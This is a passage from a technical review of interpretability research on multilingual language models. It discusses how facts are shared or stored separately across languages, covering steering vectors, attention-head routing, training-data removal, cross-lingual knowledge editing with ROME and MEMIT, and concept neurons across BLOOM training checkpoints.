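Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, counted how often each kind of failure occurs. They tested Llama 3.2 3B on 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. In their account, information about the relation reaches the last token, the model extracts the answer in English by about layer 21, and the MLPs in layers 22 to 27 convert it into the target language.

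The model answered only 21.3% of the non-English prompts correctly. In 21.7% of the failures, the correct English answer ranked first at layer 21, so the error came later. In the other 78.3%, it did not rank first, which could mean either that the model lacked the fact or that it failed to retrieve it.

These percentages depend heavily on the layer. The correct English answer ranked first in only 12% of the failures at layer 20, but in 51% at layer 26. Some of that increase may be spurious, because Lu and colleagues count any token that forms part of the correct answer, and a word fragment could match by chance. The English stage also isn't universal, since about a quarter of the correct answers came from runs in which the English answer did not rank first at layer 21.

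The researchers tried to repair both kinds of failure by adding a vector to the last token's state. For conversion errors, they computed the vector by subtracting the average state on factual prompts from the average state on prompts that ask for a word's translation. For the other errors, they used the average state on factual prompts preceded by five solved examples. They averaged both vectors over languages and relations. The table shows accuracy on test prompts, in percent.

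| Language | No vector | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 2.4 | 24.7 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
| Japanese | 6.5 | 19.5 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Korean | 10.5 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| French | 46.4 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Spanish | 36.2 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| English | 61.3 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 63.7 |

An average over hundreds of prompts can't contain the answer to a particular question, so most of the recovered answers must already have been in the model. This is strong evidence that the model has more facts available when prompted in Chinese than its 2.4% accuracy suggests.

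But part of the improvement probably comes from learning the answer format rather than from finding facts better. The test requires the answer to come immediately, and the five solved examples demonstrate that format. The recall vector also raised English accuracy by 11 points, so its benefit is not purely cross-lingual.

Attention heads provide more specific evidence. For each relation, Lu and colleagues found the five heads that mattered most on English prompts. Ablating these heads considerably damaged correct answers in other languages but had little effect on runs that had failed to reach the English answer. Once the recall vector was added to the failed runs, ablating the heads damaged those too. The vector therefore makes the model use heads that it normally uses on English prompts. But these heads move information between positions, so their involvement doesn't show which neurons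 contain the fact.

### Heads that route to the wrong country

Sun and colleagues, who state the unreachable-fact account most clearly, argue that facts are stored in neurons shared by all languages and that errors arise when attention heads fail to connect a prompt to the right neurons. When asked in English for the capital of Anna Faris's country, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct links Faris to the United States and then to Washington. When asked in Italian, it links her to Canada and answers "Toronto".

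To find the components responsible, they used attribution patching, which estimates the result of patching without running the model again for each component. They compared a run that favours the right answer with one that favours a wrong answer. The score of a component n is approximately

A(n) ≈ g × (a_right − a_wrong)

where a_right and a_wrong are its activations in the two runs. The gradient g is the rate at which the wrong run would move toward the right answer as the activation changes, on a scale where 1 closes the whole gap. For example, with a gradient of 0.1 and activations of 5 and 1, the score is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so patching this one neuron should close about 40% of the gap. Sun and colleagues then repeated the calculation backwards to find the neurons and heads that fed the important ones, and which token each head read from.

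Seven of the ten most important heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. In the Faris example, one of these heads attended to information about America in English and about Canada in Italian. Amplifying the America neurons tenfold and reversing the Canada neurons changed the Italian answer to "Washington".

They take this as proof that the model had the knowledge. But the model's error on the Italian prompt was about Faris's citizenship, and activating the America neurons supplies that fact. The intervention shows that the model can get from the United States to Washington on an Italian prompt, but doesn't show that it could have worked out from that prompt that Faris is American.

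Sun and colleagues next trained only the most important heads, using 2,000 questions in Japanese. For comparison, they trained the 100 heads with the lowest scores. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Heads trained | English | Japanese | Hebrew | Italian | Average of eight languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.0 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 20.0 | 15.3 |
| 100 lowest-ranked | 26.7 | 17.1 | 8.9 | 21.5 | 17.6 |
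| 40 highest-ranked | 27.4 | 20.3 | 9.2 | 22.1 | 18.6 |

Training the top 40 heads worked best and avoided most of the damage that training the whole model did to other abilities. But training the lowest-ranked heads produced about two thirds of the same average gain, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on choosing the heads that supposedly misroute information.

The tuning also did not close the gap between languages. English led the average of the other seven languages by 8.8 points before tuning and by 10 points after. Training on Hebrew questions instead raised accuracy by 1.2 points in Hebrew and 2.8 points in Chinese. If the model had the facts and merely misrouted Hebrew prompts, Hebrew examples should have helped Hebrew more.

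### What a successful repair leaves open

Suppose a model has separate neurons for recalling facts in English and in Japanese, and only the English neurons store a certain fact. Adding a vector that makes the model's representation of a Japanese prompt more like that of an English one could activate those neurons, and later layers could convert the result into Japanese. This would repair recall in Japanese even though the model doesn't normally use the same neurons in both languages.

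Lu and colleagues' translation vector may work partly in this way. The translation prompts are in English, while most of the factual prompts are not, so subtracting one average from the other leaves some of the difference between English and non-English contexts. A better control would be a vector made from translation instructions in Japanese or Korean.

*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) added the subject's English name to questions in other languages, which substantially improved both accuracy and consistency. This suggests that many failures begin when the model processes the name, before it starts to retrieve the fact. The result is equally compatible with the fact being stored in shared neurons that the non-English name doesn't activate and with it being stored in neurons that serve English.

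The choice of questions adds to the problem. Wang and colleagues analysed errors on facts that the model got right in English, and Sun and colleagues trained on questions that it got right in a high-resource language and wrong in a lower-resource one. Neither sample would include a fact that a model can recall only in Korean. Such facts exist. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) cites work in which models answered some questions better in languages other than English. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) introduces a more suitable test, with 50 culturally rooted questions in each language.

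### Comparisons that don't start from English

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, compared languages in which a model recalled a fact with languages in which it failed, without giving English a special role. They used GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have 128 small MLPs, called experts, in nearly every layer and use eight of them for each token. For each question, they looked for experts that the model used more in the languages where it answered correctly. They first subtracted each expert's average use in each language, so that an expert's generally high use in Hindi, for example, would not count.

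Switching off about 20 of some 6,000 experts eliminated 48.0% of GLM's correct answers and 35.5% of Qwen's. For 18% of the questions, GLM could no longer answer in any language. Switching off experts found for a different question eliminated only about 7%. Because of this control, the result is better evidence of sharing between languages than most overlap counts are, at least among languages in which recall succeeds. But each expert contains many neurons, so two languages could rely on different neurons within the same expert.

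Making the model use these experts more often did not fix its failures in other languages. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that the experts also need information from earlier layers, which the failed runs don't provide. They tried only simple versions of this intervention, so the negative result is tentative.

They also found that many failures have little to do with language. Qwen3 gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on 125 of 250 questions when they asked each one in 11 English wordings, and on 139 when they asked each one in 31 languages. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because more versions of a question mean more chances for a mixture, but a model that fails on a translation may well have failed on an English paraphrase too.

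In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that most cross-lingual errors come from uncertainty. They used questions from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one of 12 languages, and sampled ten answers to each from models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One question, from a Hindi page, was when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was established. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 1992 in Hindi, and its answers in other languages were scattered around that year. If the fact were unavailable in those languages, the guesses should have been unrelated to 1992.

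By their estimate, answers in other languages centred on the original-language answers for about 90% of the questions. This is the best evidence that models can recall facts from smaller languages when asked in other languages. For answers in words, though, the estimate averages numerical representations of the text, which only loosely tests whether the answers agree. A fact can also appear in other languages outside Wikipedia, and a model that writes out its reasoning could translate a Hebrew question into Hindi before answering.

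### Removing facts from the Persian training text

Controlling a model's training data avoids uncertainty about where it learned a fact. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training an English model with 572 million parameters on several versions of a Persian text. One version left out every sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 test facts. They then tested whether the resulting models could choose the right answer from five similar candidates.

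| Persian training text | Persian accuracy | On facts right in English | On facts wrong in English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences containing both subject and answer | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Without sentences containing the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

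The model trained without any Persian text about the subjects correctly answered 39.9% of the facts it knew in English when tested in Persian. The model with no Persian training got 27.5% right, essentially by guessing. If the rate of lucky guesses was the same for both models, real transfer accounts for about (39.9 − 27.5) / (100 − 27.5), or 17%, of the facts known in English. This estimate is somewhat too low because some of the correct English answers were also lucky guesses, but most facts learned in English still did not become available in Persian.

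Transfer was more common for subjects that appear often in the English text. For subjects mentioned one million to ten million times, accuracy in Persian reached 51%, compared with 82% for the model trained on the complete Persian text. For subjects mentioned fewer than 1,000 times, accuracy in Persian was close to chance.

Oji and colleagues also report that facts about Persian subjects transferred from English to Persian less often than general facts did (25.0% against 41.5%). The 25.0% is only six facts, because the model got just 24 of the 114 Persian facts (21.1%) right in English. The experiment did not test whether facts learned in Persian become available in English.

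The results show that recall in Persian depends heavily on Persian text, but they don't establish that the model stores the facts separately. Removing every Persian sentence about Einstein removes both the facts about him and the model's chance to learn that his Persian name refers to the same person as "Einstein". The model then couldn't reach a fact in shared neurons, because nothing would connect the Persian name to them. When the researchers put the names back in neutral sentences, accuracy fell further, to 28.0%, but such sentences don't identify the person either.

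The version with only the sentences containing both subject and answer removed still had many sentences that could identify the subject, and transfer was higher. Oji and colleagues attribute this to traces of the facts in neighbouring sentences, since the model also did better on facts it got wrong in English. Both these traces and the sentences identifying the subject could have contributed. Adding Persian sentences that identify each subject but give no clue to the tested fact would show how much of the missing transfer is due to the name alone.

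## Editing a fact in one language and testing it in others

Researchers can also edit a single fact in a trained model. Unlike suppressing or amplifying knowledge neurons, this changes the model's weights and gives it a new answer. If English, German and Hindi prompts all rely on the same stored fact, an edit made through an English prompt should also change the answers in German and Hindi, but if each language has its own copy, those answers should not change.

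### How a weight edit works

ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, rewrites part of one MLP layer. To make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it takes these steps:

1. Run the prompt and record the activations of all the layer's neurons at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". Call this list k₁. The layer's output is Wk₁, where the columns of the matrix W are the neurons' output vectors.
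2. Search for an output v₁ that would make the rest of the model answer "Rome".
3. Calculate the missing change, r₁ = v₁ − Wk₁.
4. Alter W so that the activations k₁ now produce the extra r₁, while other activations produce nearly the same output as before.

The formula for the last step is

ΔW = r₁(k₁ᵀC⁻¹) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

where C summarises the layer's activations on ordinary text. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, work out what this does to a prompt in another language. If the name produces activations k₂ there, the edit adds αr₁ to the layer's output, with

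α = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

This invented example has three neurons and leaves out C. Their activations are 2, 1 and 0 in English, and 1, 0 and 2 in German. The edit adds 0.4r₁ to the first neuron's output vector and 0.2r₁ to the second's, and leaves the third alone. The English prompt receives the whole change, (2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2)r₁ = r₁. The German prompt receives (1 × 0.4)r₁ = 0.4r₁.

ROME changes whichever neurons are active on the subject's name, without looking for neurons that contain the fact. How much the edit affects the answer to the German prompt therefore depends on whether the same neurons are active on the name in both languages.

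MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit, a later variant, restricts the change to directions that barely affect the layer's usual activations.

### English edits tested in Chinese

In *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven editing methods on models with about 7 billion parameters. They translated 1,037 test questions from ZsRE, an English question-answering dataset, into Chinese. The table shows the percentage of rephrased questions to which each of two models gave exactly the new answer.

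| Model and method | English edit, English test | English edit, Chinese test | Chinese edit, Chinese test | Chinese edit, English test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese-LLaMA-Plus, ROME | 87.9 | 6.8 | 39.9 | 8.9 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-Plus, MEMIT | 82.0 | 6.8 | 39.3 | 9.0 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-Plus, IKE | 98.4 | 69.7 | 95.4 | 77.2 |
| Baichuan2, ROME | 59.9 | 7.5 | 83.7 | 1.1 |
| Baichuan2, MEMIT | 73.2 | 11.1 | 88.5 | 1.4 |

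The weight edits mostly worked only in the language they were made in. Baichuan2 learned the new facts very well from Chinese edits, but almost none of them carried over to English. Wang and colleagues also report F1, which gives credit for partial word overlap and makes transfer look better. ROME's English edits score 26.7 on F1 when tested in Chinese, but simple fine-tuning scores 22.1 despite producing the exact answer only 0.1% of the time.

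IKE puts the new fact in the prompt, along with worked examples, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Its edits carried over to the other language far better than those of ROME and MEMIT. The models can evidently use a fact stated in one language to answer in the other, so an inability to translate does not fully explain why ROME and MEMIT failed.

However, the scoring may underestimate transfer. Questions in Chinese require answers in Chinese, so a model that gave the new answer in English would count as unchanged.

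### Editing as a measure of sharing

In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) used editing as a measurement method. Their dataset, CLIKE, has about 35,000 facts in 13 languages, with three wordings for each relation. They studied BLOOM, Qwen, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, and two versions further trained in Chinese or Hebrew.

For each language, they took 500 facts that the model knew and replaced each answer with a false but plausible one. Their sharing score for two languages is the percentage of successful edits in the first that also produce the false answer in the second. They compared this score with consistency, the percentage of facts known in the first language that the model also gets right in the second.

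Sharing scores were lower than consistency scores. For languages with different scripts, BLOOM averaged 36% on consistency and 8.4% on sharing. For languages with the same script, Mistral averaged 54.7% on consistency and 37.6% on sharing. Ifergan and colleagues conclude that a model can answer consistently across languages without a shared representation.

The difference in level is weak evidence for this because the sharing test is harder. The true answer may have appeared many times in training, while the false answer depends on one edit. A reversal in the rankings is more convincing. Cyrillic-script languages were less consistent with each other than with Latin-script languages, but edits transferred better among the Cyrillic ones.

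Script mattered in every model. Much of this could come from spelling, since "Bach" is the same string in English, French, Italian and Spanish and probably activates similar neurons in all four. The researchers also group Hindi and Bengali as Devanagari languages and find relatively high sharing between them in BLOOM and Mistral, but Bengali has its own script, so shared letters can't explain that result. In BLOOM, 28% of Italian edits also transferred to Hindi, even though the two languages use different scripts.

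Further training in a language did little to connect it to English. In the Hebrew version of Mistral, 90% of Hebrew edits succeeded in Hebrew, but only 10% of the successful ones carried over to English.

### Why transfer and storage can come apart

An edit made in one language can carry over to another even if each language has its own copy of the fact. Suppose English and Hindi prompts produce the same internal representation of the Eiffel Tower, and separate neurons for each language then retrieve "Paris" from it. An edit that adds a strong signal for Rome to the shared representation could override both sets of neurons. The Hindi answer would then change even though the edit never touched the neurons that store the fact.

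An edit can also fail to transfer when both languages rely on the same stored fact. The Hindi name may activate different neurons at the edited layer, which makes α small. Or the search in step 2 may have found a change that promotes the English word "Rome" directly instead of representing the city. The edit would then pass the English test, but later layers would have no representation of the city to turn into the Hindi word.

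To separate these cases, an experimenter could give the model the Hindi prompt and record the probabilities of the old answer, the new answer in Hindi and the new answer in English. If the probability of the English answer rises, the edit has reached the Hindi computation in the wrong form. If none of the three probabilities changes, the edit probably hasn't reached that computation.

Within English, too, a fact can be edited at layers other than those where it is stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) located 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and then edited each one at different layers. They located the facts with causal tracing, the noise-and-restore test that Fierro and colleagues later ran on multilingual models.

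At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But this near-uniform success also makes it hard to infer a fact's location from an edit, since an edit that works at almost any layer gives little evidence of where the fact was.

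Hase and colleagues tried to restore the connection between tracing results and editing success by changing the editing task. In the version closest to causal tracing, the edit had to bring back the correct answer when noise was added to the subject's name. Tracing results predicted success in this version, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, took the criticism further, testing edits to a model's truthfulness instead of its facts. Earlier work had identified 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as important for truthful answers. The best edit Wang and Veitch found at those heads worked about as well as training the whole model. So did the best edits at many random sets of 16 heads and at five of 24 randomly chosen single heads.

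The sharing score is a reasonable measure of common processing, but not of common storage. If an English edit changes the Hindi answer, both prompts must use the edited weights in a similar way, wherever the original fact is stored. Ifergan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the results of different editing methods, which shows that the score is stable. However, all the methods change the middle layers, so their agreement is not evidence about facts stored elsewhere.

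### Edits aimed at language-agnostic neurons

If languages share the neurons for a fact, changing those neurons should be an efficient way to edit the fact in every language. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) built a method on this idea in *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons*. They ran about 100,000 English factual sentences and their Chinese translations through Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-7B, and counted how often each neuron's gate was positive. For each language, they kept the neurons whose count exceeded a set fraction of the highest count in the layer (0.9 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen2). They then selected the neurons that appeared in both languages' lists.

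The middle layers and the last layer had the most neurons on both lists. Among the middle layers, the number peaked at layer 12 of 32 in Llama and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2. The sentences covered 34 relations and many subjects, so a neuron with a count this high can't be specific to one fact. It could be just as active on text that contains no facts.

To edit a fact, the researchers repeated the selection with 30 paraphrases in each language and a much lower threshold, 0.1 for Llama. This selected 68% of the neurons in each edited layer. They then searched for one set of values that, when added to these neurons' activations at the last token of the subject's name, would produce the new answer in every language. The method stores these values separately and adds them whenever a question contains the subject, so the model's weights don't change.

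For edits in English and Chinese, Llama scored an average of 74.9, compared with 67.4 for the best adapted weight-editing method. The score combines F1 and exact matches on the edited question, rephrasings, unrelated questions and questions that require reasoning from the new fact. With 12 languages, the average exact-match score was 71.0, compared with 52.2.

Targeting the shared neurons contributed almost nothing to these gains. Changing every neuron in the same layers scored 74.85, and changing a random set of the same size as the selected one scored 74.69. Each set contains two thirds of the layer, so the two would overlap heavily, but the result for all neurons shows that the selection is unnecessary. About 2 of the 7.5 points gained in the two-language test come from unrelated questions, on which the method scores 100% because it does nothing unless it detects the subject.

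A test of single layers is more relevant to sharing between languages. One set of additions at layer 12 scored 73.4, so later layers can turn the same signal into an English or a Chinese answer. But the search used both languages, so it may have found a signal with a separate part for each.

At the last layer, the score was only 33.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a single change so close to the output can't produce the right words in every language. A simpler explanation is that the edit makes its additions at the subject's name, and there is no attention layer after the last MLP to carry them to the token where the model answers. The edit therefore can't affect the answer unless the name ends the prompt.

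### Chinese and English edits as directions

In *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) wrote 1,010 facts in Chinese with the help of a language model, then aligned them with English versions. Starting in Chinese avoids the awkward phrasing and English-centred subjects of translated datasets. The table shows Llama 3 8B's percentage accuracy on the edited questions after 1,000 facts were edited with MEMIT.

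| Language of the edits | Chinese test | English test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 63.2 | 19.6 |
| English | 44.4 | 75.5 |
| Both | 63.2 | 72.7 |

The 44.4% probably doesn't reflect substantial transfer from English to Chinese. Another method, PMET, scored 43.2% in Chinese after English edits that had hardly worked in English, where it scored 19.6%. The measure compares answers token by token, so an unedited model seems to score about 43% in Chinese and 20% in English.

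Hu and colleagues then compared the weight changes at layer 12. The changes from editing in Chinese and in English had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Editing in both languages produced a change close to the sum of the two separate changes. The researchers conclude that the model stores multilingual knowledge in disjoint subspaces.

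The editing method's mathematics could produce much of this pattern. For a single fact, the cosine between two weight changes is the product of two other cosines, one between the added outputs and one between the weighted activations. Cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 would give 0.03, so the product can be close to zero even when neither cosine is. MEMIT's changes for any two small batches of facts also roughly add up, so two sets of English facts should show the same additivity.

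The neuron counts suggest the opposite. For 1,000 facts, the sets of neurons that Chinese and English edits changed most reached a Jaccard similarity of nearly 0.32. If each set holds the top 5% of neurons, two random sets would have a similarity of about 0.026. Some of the overlap may come from neurons that change with any edit. Comparing edits to unrelated facts would show whether this is the case.

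Verma and colleagues separate the two parts of the problem in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Let r₂ be the change that an edit made directly in the second language would write. They split it into a multiple of the English change and a remainder at right angles to it:

r₂ = γr₁ + r⊥

An English edit supplies αr₁, so the squared error, relative to the size of r₁, is

(γ − α)² + |r⊥|²/|r₁|²

For German in Llama, α is 0.212, γ is 0.470 and the relative length of r⊥ is 0.913. The error is about 0.07 + 0.83 = 0.90. More than nine tenths of it comes from r⊥, which no multiple of the English change could remove. Choosing the best layer separately for each fact still left a remainder of 0.77 to 0.80 across the languages.

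The researchers also trained the model to represent the same fact more similarly across languages and repeated the ROME edits. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more likely than the original.

| Language | α before | α after | Remainder before | Remainder after | Success before | Success after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 72.6% | 61.2% |
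| Hindi | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 49.6% | 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 46.7% | 59.2% |
| Chinese | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 33.6% | 39.5% |

Verma and colleagues regard the remainder as the main obstacle. But it was almost the same size for German and Hindi before training, so it can't explain why edits carried over to German so much more often. The difference in α could explain this, since the edited layer's response to English names resembled its response to German names much more than its response to Hindi names. However, raising α for Hindi didn't change the success rate, and the rate fell after α was raised for German. The training also lowered accuracy on the inference task XNLI by 4 to 8 points, so it may have damaged something else that the edits depend on.

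ROME is unreliable for these comparisons because only 50.8% of its edits succeeded in English. AlphaEdit succeeded in 97.0% of cases in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu. Even the lower figures may overstate transfer, since a model that doesn't know a fact in Urdu could prefer the false answer without any edit.

The size of the remainder is also hard to interpret. Many different changes to a layer might produce the same answer, and the search in step 2 stops at one of them. Separate searches in English and Hindi could therefore end in different directions even if either result would work in both languages. Measuring the remainder between two English wordings of the same fact would show how much of it is due to language. Verma and colleagues say that their findings do not rule out shared representations. The error they calculate was also only weakly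 related to how much worse English edits did than direct ones, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.22.

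## Training checkpoints and the point at which concept neurons become shared

Most of the experiments so far examined models after training. If one neuron in a finished model responds to earthquakes in both English and Spanish, it may have done so from the start, or it may have replaced separate neurons for each language. Checkpoints can help distinguish these possibilities. In Pythia, checkpoints showed that the German neuron detected German well before the model relied on it to complete phrases.

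Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, used checkpoints to follow concept neurons in three models. Two are BLOOM models, which cover 46 natural languages. They analysed BLOOM-560M in most detail and also studied the larger BLOOM-7B1. Few BLOOM checkpoints are public, so they also trained their own model, with about 257 million parameters, on 16 languages. They saved it at every power of two up to step 131,072 and at every 5,000th step.

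### Average precision as a concept score

The concepts are 200 word senses, such as "earthquake", "joy" and "kitchen" (100 of them for BLOOM-7B1 and the new model). For each concept, the researchers took 100 to 1,000 English Wikipedia sentences that contain it and 1,000 from the other concepts' sentences. They machine-translated all the sentences, then recorded each MLP neuron's highest activation in each sentence and measured how well this number separates sentences with the concept from those without it.

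The measure is average precision, which Kojima and colleagues used to find units for a language. The sentences are ranked from the neuron's highest activation to its lowest. Precision at a given sentence is the share of sentences up to that point that contain the concept. The neuron's score is the average of the precisions at the sentences that contain the concept.

| Rank | Activation | Mentions an earthquake | Precision |
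| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | Yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | 7 | Yes | 2/2 |
| 3 | 4 | No | |
| 4 | 3 | Yes | 3/4 |
| 5 | 1 | No | |
| 6 | 0 | No | |

The score is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.92. A neuron that ranked the three earthquake sentences in the top three places would score 1. In the real data, a neuron unrelated to the concept gets a score about equal to the share of sentences that contain the concept, which is between 9% and 50%.

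Average precision depends only on how a neuron's activations rank the sentences within each language. If a neuron's activation is 2 higher on every Spanish sentence than on its English original, its score is the same in both languages, so an additive neuron counts as shared. A conjunctive neuron that responds only to English sentences about earthquakes would score well in English and near chance in Spanish.

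For each concept, Riemenschneider and Frank correlated the scores of all neurons in one language with their scores in another. The correlation is high if the neurons that pick out earthquakes in English also tend to do so in Spanish. They also counted how many of the top 500 neurons the two languages shared.

### Changes during training

In BLOOM-560M, the correlation was weak at step 1,000 and much stronger at step 100,000, then hardly changed. Late in training, two languages shared about 83 of their top 500 neurons. This is far above chance, since two random lists of 500 from the model's approximately 98,000 MLP neurons would have two or three in common. Riemenschneider and Frank call the overlap remarkable given the more than 200 million parameters in the MLPs, but the number of neurons is the relevant comparison.

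Like the counts for translated facts, this count has no comparison between different concepts, such as "earthquake" in English and "joy" in Spanish, so it is unclear how many of the 83 neurons are specific to the concept.

A shared script explains only part of the pattern. Languages in the Latin alphabet tended to align with each other, as did Hindi and Marathi, which share a script. But four Dravidian languages aligned closely despite having different scripts. In the researchers' own model, Germanic and Romance languages aligned better with each other than with Zulu, Swahili and related languages, although all use the Latin alphabet.

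At step 1,000, concept neurons were most concentrated in the first layer, probably because the model was relying on particular words. By step 100,000, many were in later layers, and languages shared the most neurons in layers 10 to 17 of 24. The early layers still had many concept neurons, but few were shared by several languages.

Riemenschneider and Frank also trained classifiers to identify the language from the model's state at a random token. At step 1,000, the classifiers worked well at every layer. At step 400,000, accuracy was only 57% in the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then recovered. They suggest that the middle layers came to represent text in a less language-specific way, while the last layers kept the information needed to choose the next word. However, between the two steps, accuracy fell most in the first layer, where languages share few concept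 neurons, so the loss of language information and the sharing of concepts seem to be partly separate changes.

These averages do not show that shared neurons replaced separate ones. A top-500 list always contains 500 neurons, even if the model has not yet learned the concept, so the low overlap at step 1,000 could come from neurons that detect particular words. One would have to follow individual neurons between checkpoints to see whether a neuron that responds to the concept of an earthquake in Spanish begins to respond to it in English, or whether a new neuron replaces it.

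Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, took a similar approach with learned features, training one set of 16,384 on the middle-layer states of several checkpoints together to compare the same feature over time. They estimated how much each feature helped the model choose the right verb form at each checkpoint. In their account, more universal features gradually replaced those for particular tokens and languages. This supports replacement, but for subject-verb agreement rather than facts.

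### Activating concept neurons found in Spanish

Riemenschneider and Frank used Spanish sentences to find the top 500 neurons for each concept. To see what these neurons do, they fixed each one at its median value on sentences containing the concept and had BLOOM-560M generate 100 texts from only a start marker.

At step 10,000, most texts were in Spanish, but many were in English, Portuguese or Chinese. The "earthquake" neurons produced Spanish text about a tremor. At step 100,000, English was the most common language, followed by Chinese and Spanish. At step 400,000, English dominated, with texts such as "Strong earthquakes occurred in Japan on Saturday." Neurons found with Chinese sentences showed the same trend.

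The early checkpoint may be mislabeled. In *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024) found that the public BLOOM-560M files for steps 10,000 and 500,000 are identical, so at least one label must be wrong, and they discarded both. The file probably comes from early in training, because its output is so different from that of steps 100,000 to 400,000.

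The most likely explanation for the change is that the neurons first carried both the concept and a signal for Spanish, and later carried mainly the concept, so the model used the languages most common in its training data. The change helps distinguish additive neurons from concept-only ones, which the scores cannot do, because fixing additive neurons at their Spanish values should push the model toward Spanish.

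The neurons could also push the output toward their language, but too weakly to overcome the model's preference for English. Neurons found with Swahili sentences produced little Swahili at any checkpoint, so the language of the output doesn't fully show what the neurons encode. The researchers counted the languages of the texts but only gave examples of their topics. One text from the Chinese "earthquake" neurons begins with the risk to a city and its infrastructure, which is only loosely related to earthquakes.

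Steps 10,000 and 100,000 correspond to roughly 6 and 57 billion tokens of training text. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages and saved 200 checkpoints, which give a finer timeline. When asked to translate single words, the model at first mostly copied words from the prompt. It began to translate words that share no tokens with their translations at about 11 billion tokens, which falls between those two steps. The models differ too much for an exact comparison, but both relied on surface forms early in training and later developed the ability to connect languages by meaning.

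### Limited capacity as an explanation

Riemenschneider and Frank explain the change as compression. If BLOOM-560M used a separate neuron for every concept in each of its 46 languages, it would run out of neurons after about 2,100 concepts. It could cover far more if it used one neuron per concept and other neurons to choose the language. On this account, the model first memorises each language separately, and training favours shared neurons once capacity becomes scarce. Superposition makes the limit less strict but causes interference. *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) had already proposed that BERT is multilingual because its number of parameters is limited.

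Riemenschneider and Frank also calculated mutual information, which measures how well a concept's scores in one language predict its scores in another. It rose along with the correlation. This shows that the representations became more redundant between languages, but not that limited capacity was the cause. Training might favour shared neurons even in a model with spare capacity, because they learn from text in every language.

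If the compression account is right, larger models should share neurons between languages less than smaller models trained on the same text, because they have more capacity. Equal or greater sharing in larger models would be evidence against the account.

Some results fit the prediction. Stańczak and colleagues found that units for grammar overlapped less in larger architectures. In the BLOOM family, Wang, Minervini and Ponti found the most overlap in the smallest of three models for most of training. But both groups selected the top 50 entries of a layer's output vector, which is longer in larger models. Random selection would give an average of 2.4, 1.6 and 1.2 shared entries in the three BLOOM models, from smallest to largest, so some decline with size is automatic.

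Wang and colleagues emphasise that overlap rose steadily only in the largest model. In each of the others, it fell almost to zero at one checkpoint. They take this as a sign that small models are more prone to bad phases in training. The fall in BLOOM-560M came at step 600,000 and may be due to a faulty file, since Riemenschneider and Frank excluded two of that model's checkpoints because they appeared to be corrupted.

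Other results go against the prediction. Lindsey and colleagues found that languages share features to a greater extent in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) reports that shared neurons matter more in newer generations of models. Neither comparison isolates the effect of capacity, because newer models often learn from more text per parameter, which could itself increase the pressure to compress.

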